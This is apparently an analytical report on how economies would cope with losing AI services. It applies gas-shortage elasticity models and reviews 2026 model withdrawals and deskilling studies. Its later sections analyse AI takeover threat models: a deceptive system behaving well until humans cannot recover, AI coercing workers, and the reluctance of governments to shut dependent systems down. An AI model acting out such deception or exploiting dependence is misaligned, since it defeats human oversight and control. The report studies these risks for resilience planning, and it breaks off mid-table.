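Anthropic lost, without notice, the right to offer its newest models to many of its customers. In June 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a restricted group of users. It also released Claude Fable 5, which Schenck (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* as essentially a locked-down version of Mythos 5. On 12 June, days after the launch, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access because of export control concerns, according to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026).

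The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, saying that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

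This sudden loss of one of the most capable models in the world is poor evidence about dependence, because customers had used Fable 5 for only a few days and had hardly had time to build their work around it. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so customers could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. The loss of a model that thousands of firms had relied on for a year would be better evidence.

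When Fable 5 came back, the fallback to an older model was built into the product. A new filter blocked more requests related to hacking, including some harmless coding and debugging, and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8.

Developers who use OpenAI's models through the coding tool Cursor had far more notice. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI said it could not be sure that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff date, the longest notice the contract allowed, but would not supply any new models before then.

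That gave developers about eleven weeks, the same time German firms had between Russia's first cut to Nord Stream 1 and the complete stop. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists three options for developers. They could pay OpenAI directly and connect their account to Cursor, though this would not work for autocomplete or background agents. They could also install OpenAI's own coding agent inside Cursor or pick another company's model from Cursor's menu.

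Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic and that he was negotiating with OpenAI. It was unclear from reports at the time whether OpenAI would cut off access on the proposed date. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

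The two cases are a poor test of how much eleven weeks of notice helps, because users had an easy alternative in both and would probably have coped with or without warning.

### Another supplier, an older model or no AI

People who lose an AI service can replace it with another company's AI, an older or locally run model, or their own work. The 2026 withdrawals partly tested the first two options and did not test the third.

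Switching to another supplier can take minutes, since the user keeps the same tools and habits and an AI still does the work, but only if the other supplier has spare capacity. According to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026), a week after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for each use, and one of its engineers said it would come back when "capacity allows". Anthropic could offer to take a twentieth of Cursor's traffic, but a company that is rationing its best model could hardly absorb most of a large rival's customers overnight. Rival carmakers also did not make up for the missing Japanese cars in 2011.

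Switching suppliers also works only if the cause of the loss affects just one of them. In November 2025 a fault at the internet company Cloudflare took ChatGPT offline along with other services around the world. A government order, a power failure or a discovery that AI systems were acting against their users could also affect several suppliers at once, though this is an inference.

An older model needs fewer computers, but it helps only if the user can still reach it. Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for Fable 5, but it runs on Anthropic's servers and would be useless if Anthropic went offline. A model that a firm had downloaded onto its own machines would still work, provided the firm had bought the machines beforehand. A downloaded model is the closest equivalent to stored gas that an AI user can have, although using it doesn't deplete it.

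*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* gives a rough idea of how much output a developer might lose at each step down. In this study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that tools that complete lines of code raised the number of code changes by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work in conversation with the developer brought the gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. The losses in the table are this report's calculations, made by working backwards from these gains for a developer who uses all three kinds of tool.

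| What the developer still has | Fall in code changes |
|---|---|
| Line completion and conversational agents | 14% |
| Line completion only | 50% |
| No AI | 64% |

The number of code changes overstates the damage from losing AI, because AI raised the number of finished releases by only 30 per cent. Reversing that gain would cut releases by 23 per cent. But this assumes that people can still work as well without AI as they did before they had it, and the Korean student who had never coded without ChatGPT had no earlier level to return to. Either way, a developer who lost only the newest agents would lose far less than one who lost all AI tools.

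A smooth switch from OpenAI to Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that people could cope without AI. It shows a high σ between two brands of the same input, but the damage from losing all AI depends on the σ between AI and human work. Similarly, Germany could buy Norwegian gas to replace Russian gas in 2022, but this did not make it easier for glassmakers to operate without gas.

The first kind of substitution may even make the third harder. A firm that can always change suppliers has little reason to keep staff who can do the work unaided, or to let them practise (another inference). It could handle outages at single suppliers without trouble and still have nobody who can do the work if all its suppliers fail at once.

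## What the gas model implies for a loss of AI services

Nobody has yet measured what happens when an economy that relies on AI loses most of it, because the withdrawals so far were short or left people with another AI to switch to. The CES formula from the gas debate can't replace that measurement, but it does show that the damage would depend heavily on the size of the shortage. At the same elasticity of substitution, it gives small losses for a shortage the size of Germany's and enormous ones for a near-total cut.

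### Losses from larger cuts

The table shows how much output falls when the input share α is kept at 1 per cent, as for German gas. The figures are inferred from the formula. Neither the share nor any value of σ is an estimate for AI.

| σ | 20% cut | 50% cut | 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

We can read the middle column as a single shock at three times. Suppose a country permanently loses half of its AI services and, for illustration, that σ is 0.05 for the first three months, 0.2 for the rest of the year and 0.5 after that. Output is 36 per cent below normal in the first period, 3.4 per cent in the second and 1 per cent in the third. The average loss over the first year is about 12 per cent.

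Time to adjust helps much less after a 90 per cent cut. Raising σ from 0.05 to 0.2 only reduces the loss from 87 to 68 per cent of output, and σ must be close to 0.5 before the loss falls below 10 per cent.

Germany's net shortfall of gas in 2022–23 was only about 20 per cent. If σ is about 0.14, as inferred from Germany's spending on gas, a cut of that size reduces output by 0.5 per cent, a 50 per cent cut reduces it by 8 per cent, and a 90 per cent cut reduces it by 79 per cent. Germany's experience is therefore reassuring about moderate shortages, but not about the loss of nearly all of an input.

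The losses grow so quickly because each remaining unit becomes more valuable as the input gets scarcer. The input accounts for half of all spending once its supply has fallen by a little over a fifth at σ = 0.05, by 68 per cent at σ = 0.2, and by 99 per cent at σ = 0.5. Well beyond that point, output falls almost in proportion to the remaining input, much as it would under Leontief production.

### When a small share stops helping

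In the model, a large cut in AI services does great damage even if they are a very small part of the economy. Their share does matter a great deal for a 20 per cent cut, as Moll and colleagues point out. If α is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the loss at σ = 0.05 falls from 2.7 to 0.3 per cent. But for a 50 per cent cut it only falls from 36 to 28 per cent, and for a 90 per cent cut from 87 to 86 per cent, because the share of spending that went to an input matters much less once that input has become the bottleneck.

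The share, α, matters again when substitution is easier. At σ = 0.5, a 90 per cent cut reduces output by 0.9 per cent if α is 0.1 per cent, 8.3 per cent if it is 1 per cent and 47 per cent if it is 10 per cent. So the small size of the AI sector is a decent reason to expect small losses in the years after AI services are lost, but a poor reason to expect them in the first weeks.

### Where the formula is weakest

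A constant σ is hardest to believe for extreme cuts. People who lost a fifth of their AI services could drop the least important uses. If they lost nine-tenths, they would also have to give up uses for which they had no substitute, so σ would probably be lower.

The elasticity of substitution could also be higher. At σ = 0.05, a 50 per cent cut would raise the input's share of total spending to more than 99 per cent, far above the 20 per cent that Moll and colleagues consider unreasonable for gas. Long before AI became that expensive, people would pay others to do the work without it.

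How much this helps depends on how much the human alternative costs. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text) processed through the model marketplace OpenRouter, notes that an hour of a developer's time is worth far more than the few dollars of AI use that can save it. Suppose people can replace all AI work at 20 times the cost, such as $60 of a developer's time for $3 of AI use, and the economy needs this work in fixed proportion to its output. After a 90 per cent cut in AI services, output would fall by 15 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if people could not replace any of the AI work. If people cost 100 times as much as AI, output would fall by 45 per cent.

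In the first case, about 15 per cent of the economy's other resources would have to move into work that AI used to do. If those resources were mostly labour, that would be roughly one worker in seven. The calculated limit on the damage therefore applies only once enough people with the right skills are available. In the first week, employers might be unable to find them at any wage.

Current spending may also be a misleading measure of AI's importance. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income going to computers rose to about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent. Over the same decades computers spread everywhere, and chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect with σ below 1. Spending on AI could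 likewise shrink as a share of the economy while people come to depend on it more, and a value of α taken from later accounts would make them look less exposed.

A third weakness is that annual output is a poor measure of whether a society can defend itself. If output fell by 87 per cent for one week and then recovered, the year's loss would be 1.7 per cent, less than the fall in US GDP after the 1973 oil shock. But a week without working payments or communications could decide a conflict. Annual output can also overstate the damage, because GDP counts restaurant meals as well as electricity, and a country could lose a third of its output and still defend itself if it kept the essential third running.

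### What we know about σ for AI

No one seems to have estimated how easily an economy could replace AI after a sudden loss. The closest evidence comes from research on how much AI might speed up economic growth. The size of that speedup depends on how well abundant AI can substitute for whatever remains scarce.

Jones and Tonetti divide production into tasks that machines or people can do. When σ between tasks is below 1, each task is a "weak link", because even an unlimited amount of every other task can't make up for the one in shortest supply. They use a σ of 0.3, based mainly on research on substitution between capital and labour. One review of that research supports an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on σ between tasks, because firms can also change which tasks they automate, which makes capital and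 labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves.

At σ = 0.3 and a 1 per cent share, the formula gives losses of 0.3, 1.7 and 39 per cent for the three cuts in the table. These losses are probably too low for the first weeks, since Jones and Tonetti study changes over decades. The elasticity estimates also concern machines and buildings in general. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labour markets in developing countries, notes that the 0.5–0.7 estimate for its most important parameter, the elasticity between AI and labour, isn't specific to AI.

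We know little about the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) infers a value of 1.17 from recent data, with a standard error of 1.64. That estimate is consistent with zero and with a value high enough to make losing AI a minor nuisance.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute between computing power and researchers' work, in order to assess whether AI that improves itself would soon run out of computing power for experiments. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

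Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This implies a σ of 2.58. But the newest models kept growing, so an experiment at close to their full size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they got a σ of -0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a 1 per cent share, a 90 per cent cut would reduce output by 1.2 per cent if σ is 2.58 and by 90 per cent if it is zero.

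Whitfill and Wu had no good way to choose between their two estimates. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report of OpenAI's ratio in 2024. With the larger of their two standard errors, the lower estimate is compatible with a σ of up to about 0.7. Neither estimate measures dependence on AI, because they assume that AI did none of the research work before 2025.

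Later theoretical work hasn't settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and several uses of computing power as possible bottlenecks in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a σ between 0 and 1 for research tasks. It doesn't cover shortages of computing power for experiments, which it leaves to future research.

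Better data on the present economy might not be enough either. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a reply to a forecast that AI could greatly increase growth, argues that today's economy-wide elasticity of substitution can't show whether a bottleneck exists. A high average could include a small group of tasks with no substitute, and nobody would notice them until supplies ran short (an inference).

Others doubt that past elasticities apply to AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones underestimates how general AI will become. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 per cent. If the blogger is right, AI will replace people more easily than earlier machines did, but people won't necessarily find it easier to replace AI.

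### Why adding AI is a poor guide to losing it

Even within the formula, losing an input can lower output far more than gaining more of it would raise output. At σ = 0.2 and a 1 per cent share for AI, an unlimited supply of AI would raise output by only 0.3 per cent, whereas losing 90 per cent of AI would lower it by 68 per cent.

The same holds for much larger shares. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 per cent. The CES formula gives the same increase at σ = 0.2 if an input with a 50 per cent share becomes unlimited. If the supply of that input halved instead, output would fall by 41 per cent. So a forecast that AI will add little to growth is not evidence that losing it would do little harm. Jones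 (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can do great harm.

The formula also assumes that every change is reversible. If an economy lost nine-tenths of its computing power, the formula would predict the output that today's labour and other equipment could have produced when computing power was last that low. But people then had typists, paper files and procedures that made use of them. Firms got rid of these when they no longer needed them, and they could not restore the old system just by buying filing cabinets, because they would also need staff who knew how it worked.

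Jones and Tonetti leave this problem out by assuming that there is no "de-automation", meaning that once machines take over a task, people never take it back. This is reasonable for a study of long-run growth, and they defend it by pointing out that their data cover periods of a decade or more. After a sudden loss of AI, though, people would have to take tasks back, and a model that rules this out can't be used to estimate how long it would take.

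### Lost skills

People can take work back from AI only if they still know how to do it. If their skills have faded, σ between AI and human work will be lower when AI services are lost, and will stay low until they retrain.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine, and it is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors got worse without AI after getting used to it. That study followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix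 of patients could explain part of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study compared the work of 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations beforehand and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but showed no significant change once it was gone. The margin of error for the experienced group still allows a fall to about 23 per cent, so the Norwegian and Polish results may not conflict.

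In both countries the doctors still performed colonoscopies themselves, and the AI only helped them look. These studies therefore provide little evidence about people who hand over a whole task for years, or who never learn it. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, worries more about those who never learn. He argues that when AI output looks good enough, firms hire fewer beginners and lose the apprenticeships that produce experts, but don't notice until something goes wrong. His paper brings together existing research and doesn't measure how far this has gone.

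If skills do fade, they may not return when the AI disappears. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) presents a theoretical model with a tipping point below which people explore and experiment too little to maintain their ability to adapt. In the model, taking the AI away doesn't bring them back above that point. The result reverses if AI encourages people to explore.

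Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which people need existing skill and practice to learn, and forget what they delegate. In their simulations, human skill collapses once AI reaches roughly 85 per cent of expert ability, and they describe the loss as nearly irreversible. But the 85 per cent threshold is a hypothesis, because they fitted the rate of forgetting in each of four fields to a single observation and tested the model on school maths scores, using internet access as the measure of delegation.

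Their own equation also implies a faster recovery than they suggest. If AI disappears completely and people have to do everything themselves, a population with no skill regains half of full skill in about a twentieth of the time that Park and colleagues give for recovery. It still matters how far skill has fallen. Getting from 5 to 90 per cent of full skill takes about six times as long as getting from 80 to 90 per cent. (Both results are inferences from the equation.)

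Practice without AI could prevent much of the loss of skill. In the simulations, people who had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI kept almost twice as much skill as those who didn't. Park and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17 per cent lower than others in an exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline.

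*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, says that an organisation can have the right to switch off an AI system but be too dependent on it to do so. It suggests keeping independent fallback systems and human expertise, and testing the switch to them in advance. The tests probably matter most for the first few days after a loss of service. Hospital staff who last used a manual procedure five years ago may be able to relearn it within a month, but patients will need treatment on the day the service fails.

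## Whether resilience arguments about AI takeover assume long-run substitution

When an AI service fails by accident, its supplier tries to restore it. In an AI takeover, where AI systems gain control over society against people's will, the systems people rely on would be working against them. Some researchers think dependence on AI would make a takeover easier, because a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers and users did not intend) would need fewer capabilities to defeat a society that could hardly function without it. We call this the lowered-threshold claim. The resilience argument is the reply that society would adapt to the loss or hostility of its AI systems, so dependence does not make a takeover much easier.

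Germany had adapted well to life without Russian gas by spring 2023, but it had at least nine months to do so. Its success is weak evidence about how well people could do without AI during a two-week takeover attempt. Whether sceptics of the lowered-threshold claim mistake long-run substitution for short-run substitution depends on how much time they assume people would have to adapt, and when they would have it.

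### How dependence could make a takeover easier

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world that hands more and more work to AI until it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many AI systems fail together. A system that seeks influence does best by behaving well until that point, after which it may gain more from letting the failure happen and controlling what is left. Because people can no longer recover, a system that was once too weak to take over might now succeed without having become more capable (an inference). Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

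In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could also stop them from taking it back. These problems are separate, so a country would need both the power to remove its AI systems and a replacement for their work, without which it might not survive the first month.

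*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without a sudden attack. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The paper compares a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its population, and automation would weaken that limit.

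Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with abrupt takeovers, but it also bears on how hard an abrupt one would be. To seize power by force today, an AI system would need many armed people to obey it. If the army consisted mostly of machines, control of their software might be enough. (This is an inference.)

The gradual scenario can also lead to the abrupt one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Even if a takeover took twenty years to become possible, it could be completed within a week.

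Dependence also affects how many AI systems are running and what they can access. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they outnumbered people, had more resources and coordinated. An economy that uses AI for most of its work would already have given AI systems the numbers and much of the access they would need (this is also an inference).

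The CES formula can illustrate how the threshold might change over time. Suppose, crudely, that a society's ability to defend itself is proportional to its output, and that a takeover attempt removes 90 per cent of its AI services, which account for 1 per cent of spending. If σ is 0.05 in the first weeks, 13 per cent of output remains, and the attacker needs about an eighth of the strength it would need against an undisturbed society. If σ has risen to 0.5 a few years later, 92 per cent of output remains, and dependence hardly helps the attacker. A proponent and a sceptic could therefore both describe this society correctly if one had the first weeks in mind and the other later years.

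### What sceptics assume about time

The best-known version of the resilience argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades", as electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work to benefit from it.

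That estimate concerns how long AI takes to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for how long people would need to recover from losing it. They adopt a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", which has no time limit, so a country could meet it whether it recovered in a week or in ten years.

The accusation that sceptics assume long-run elasticities is therefore only partly fair. Their argument relies mainly on adjustment before an attack. If AI spreads slowly, firms can discover failures while the stakes are low, and governments can strengthen defences. The sceptics define a resilience strategy as taking action now to cope better with unexpected developments later. This resembles filling gas storage before the winter. People can respond quickly because they have already done the work that takes years.

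Governments may not invest enough in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on protection against pandemics and other large risks. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), proposes ways to improve resilience without drastic state action and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for it. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, which the World Bank published, Narayanan is more optimistic about catastrophic risks and concludes that "we have work to do but we're on track". That conclusion is hard to accept for any defence that depends on public money, because governments have been reluctant to provide it.

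The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend also do more against an attack than against the loss of a service. They include email filters, better protection for critical infrastructure and AI tools that find security flaws before attackers do. These could keep a hostile AI out of a port's computers, but they would not get the ships unloaded if the port had relied on that AI to schedule its cranes (an inference).

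The history of electrification supports the sceptics in one way and undermines them in another. It is a good reason to expect that most organisations will not depend deeply on AI within a few years. But if it takes decades to reorganise a factory around a new technology, it could also take a long time to reorganise one that has lost it. Returning to an old method should be faster than inventing a new one, provided somebody still remembers the old method. (Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss this case.)

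They would probably object that people won't hand over control so completely. They think an AI system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that detecting deception is an engineering problem. They contrast this with the view that a superintelligent system would "bide its time" until it could win. Estimating σ can't settle that disagreement. If developers can reliably catch a deceptive system early, there will be no sudden contest.

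Narayanan and Kapoor also reject scenarios in which AI abilities grow explosively, and say they see no need to describe the world beyond the one they expect. Their essay therefore gives little guidance on what would happen if they were wrong about the speed of AI progress. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

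Proponents also make assumptions about time. In the comments under his post, Christiano agreed that armed machines would take over soon after people lost control, and guessed that the delay might be on the order of a year, much longer than the days or weeks that would make adaptation hopeless. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. We infer from this that people might have more time if the upheaval disrupted the industries that build AI.

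The table compares the periods. Its estimates by the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee concern AI's own dependence on people.

| Source | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | AI's spread through the economy |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None given | Recovery from a shock |
| Christiano | On the order of a year | From loss of control to open takeover |
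| Cotra | Probably less than 10 years | Until AI could survive without people |
| Lee | About 50 years | Until AI could survive without people |
| Lee | Possibly decades | Restarting chip factories after losing all their staff |

Christiano, Kulveit and colleagues, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not frame their arguments in terms of elasticities. The comparison with σ is an inference.

### Why people might have less time than Germany had

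High gas prices gave German firms a long warning. A misaligned AI that was waiting for the right moment would have no reason to make its services worse or more expensive beforehand. Customers would see low prices and good results until the day of the attempt. If the delay of about a year that Christiano guessed at began without anyone noticing, it would be of little use for finding alternatives. (Both points are inferences.)

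Cheap AI would also encourage people to adjust in the wrong direction. The Le Chatelier principle applies to falling prices too. When AI gets cheaper, firms can, over time, close the departments that used to do its work, so a long quiet period before an attack could make society more vulnerable. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to start even before AI can do the work, because people have little reason to learn a skill that AI will soon make worthless. They also expect anyone who holds back to be at a competitive disadvantage. A hospital that pays for staff it needs only in an emergency has higher costs every year than one that doesn't.

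People also have to find out what has failed before they can replace it. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argued that a world with many expert AI systems could become hard for people to understand. Today, somebody who introduces AI into a workplace often has to understand the work quite well, but AI may take over the job of introducing it too. By contrast, managers of Japanese-owned car plants in 2011 at least knew which parts were missing.

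The alternatives could also fail at the same time. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about techniques for keeping AI safe. Using several is much safer than using one only if they don't tend to fail under the same conditions. Suppose a country buys equal amounts of AI from five suppliers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of turning hostile. On average the country loses 5 per cent of its AI services whether or not the failures are related. But if they are independent, the chance of losing all five suppliers is about one in three million, and if one failure always means five, the chance is one in twenty. (The numbers are invented.)

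Narayanan and Kapoor share this concern. They warn that a flaw in one AI model could affect every product built on it, just as computer worms spread among machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They want more competition and more open models, which anyone can download and run. This would give a country more substitutes for a bad model, but it would also create more places a bad model could come from, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

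### Why AI systems might not all turn at once

A successful takeover might require most AI systems to cooperate, or at least to fail at a convenient moment. A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that they would, because the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a general catastrophe and might police one another. The commenter compared the scenario to every head of government staging a coup on the same day, which is possible in principle but not likely. Another commenter replied that failures can spread without a shared plan, as they did when many of China's military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century.

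The Chinese example shows that tight coordination isn't necessary, but also that the result may be a divided world. Carl Shulman, who also commented on Christiano's post, imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and automated army stayed under human control. He expected outcomes closer to the extremes, with people either fixing their AI systems or losing control almost completely. Still, if some reliable systems remained, defenders would lose only part of their AI services, and the gas calculations showed that small elasticities help a great deal with partial losses.

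The remaining AI would have to be available where people needed it. Germany could bring in Norwegian gas because the pipelines existed. A country that had lost its own AI systems would need a working connection to the foreign ones, enough spare computers at the other end and some way to tell that the foreign systems were safe. Checking them could take longer than connecting to them. (These are inferences.)

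Buffers would also help, even though nobody can stockpile an AI's answers. Shops have food on their shelves, hospitals have medicines and fuel for their generators, and companies can postpone much of their office work. A country could probably do without AI-written reports for months, but if it lost an AI that kept the electricity grid stable, engineers would have to take over almost immediately. The country's total spending on AI would be the same in both cases, which is one reason a single σ and a single share are poor guides to the first days.

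### How long AI could manage without people

AI systems need electricity, chips, cooling and repairs, which people currently provide or maintain. An AI that killed or lost all the people who maintain its data centres would soon stop running. In January 2026, Cotra defined a "self-sufficient" AI population in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence as one that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. Such a population would need robots to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build replacements for worn-out machines.

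In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by about 40 years on when such a population will exist. Cotra thinks it might exist within five years and probably will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening. He argues that today's humanoid robots handle objects badly, break down too often and cost too much to repair. Once there is a prototype with human abilities, he expects that putting 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots to work will take another 10 to 20 years.

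Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is consistent with rapid growth in manufacturing. If companies built 10,000 such robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th (this report's calculation). Cotra replies that the robots' bodies may matter less than their ability to think, and that a very intelligent AI might find a quicker route, such as tiny self-copying machines modelled on living cells.

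They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the workers know which settings each machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable. She also expects AI to become good at learning by trial and error.

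The same example can be turned around. If Cotra is right, much of the knowledge of how to run a chip factory will one day be in AI systems, and people who lost those systems would be in the position of Lee's survivors. The better AI becomes at managing without people, the harder it may be for people to manage without AI. (This is an inference, and neither of them draws it.)

AI's dependence on people also looks different over days than over years. A data centre doesn't need a new chip factory to get through the next month, because the chips it already has can work for much longer than that. They are its buffer. Its electricity supply is more urgent, since an operator who still controls the grid can cut off a building within hours. In a short contest, then, people would gain little from the fact that AI can't make its own chips, but a lot from being able to cut its power. In a contest lasting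 many years, the chips would matter too. (This is also an inference.)

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while still needing people for important physical work, and that they might manipulate or coerce some people into building what they lack. An AI could therefore attempt a takeover before it became self-sufficient. It would still have to become self-sufficient before causing human extinction, unless it was willing to shut down as a result.

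How much power this leaves people depends on how many of them AI needs. Cotra suggests that a largely automated economy might need only thousands of people, wearing cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world need somebody nearby. An AI could perhaps bribe or threaten a few thousand workers. Tens of millions would be much harder to control, but to strike they would have to organise while depending on the same electricity, food deliveries and communications as everybody else (an inference).

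### The cost of switching AI off

Even if people could survive without AI, they might not dare to switch it off. Fear of the damage to industry led German leaders to reject a gas embargo in March 2022, although the gas would probably have lasted. An AI system could benefit from the same fear without threatening anyone. The more a country depends on it, the stronger the evidence of danger the government will want before it acts. (The comparison is an inference.)

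Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it. This is convincing for a robot that is still being tested, since nothing else depends on it. Shutting down a system that schedules most of a country's freight would be far more disruptive, so its owners would have reason to look for a less drastic solution first.

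By the gas formula, switching off 90 per cent of AI services for a week at σ = 0.05 would cost about 1.7 per cent of a year's output. If only one alarm in twenty was real, stopping one takeover attempt would take twenty such shutdowns, which together would cost a third of a year's output. Keeping control of society would be worth that much output. But nineteen of the shutdowns would be responses to false alarms, some patients might die in each, and a government would be unlikely to keep ordering them for long.

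A shutdown of one-fifth of AI services for a week would cost only about 0.05 per cent of a year's output, roughly a thirtieth as much. A government that could identify the dangerous systems and switch off only those would find it much easier to act early. This is a strong argument for good monitoring and for having several unrelated suppliers. It fails if the authorities can't tell which systems to trust. (These calculations and the conclusions from them are inferences, and the formula leaves out deaths, panic and damage to equipment.)

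Governments could also decide in advance when to switch AI off. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "circuit breakers" that regulators introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed. These rules pause trading in an emergency, so nobody has to argue about whether to stop it during the crash. Stock markets can close for a few minutes without much harm, but an intensive care unit would need a way to carry on without its AI before switching it off.

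Waiting gave Germany time to fill its gas storage in 2022. Delay might instead help a hostile AI, which could use the time to gain access to more systems or reduce its need for people. On AXRP, Christiano warned that people would eventually be unable to take back the work they had delegated to AI. A government that waits until it is certain of the threat may by then be unable to shut the AI down.

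### When each side is right

A simple rule captures much of the disagreement. The time people go without a service is the length of the takeover attempt or the time they need to replace the service, whichever is shorter, minus the time their buffers cover. Suppose an attempt lasts two weeks, people have no buffer, and they need a year to replace the lost AI. They go without it for two weeks. If they adapted four times as fast and needed only three months, they would still go without it for two weeks. A two-week buffer would protect them completely in both cases.

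If the contest lasts a year instead, adaptability is worth a great deal. With a two-week buffer, people who need a year to replace the AI go without it for 50 weeks, while people who need three months go without it for about 11. (The rule assumes that replacement starts on the first day and arrives all at once.)

How much they suffer in each of those weeks depends mostly on how much of the service they have lost. The next table combines these conditions, and its verdicts are inferences.

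| Length of contest | AI services lost | Time to replace them | Which side is closer to right |
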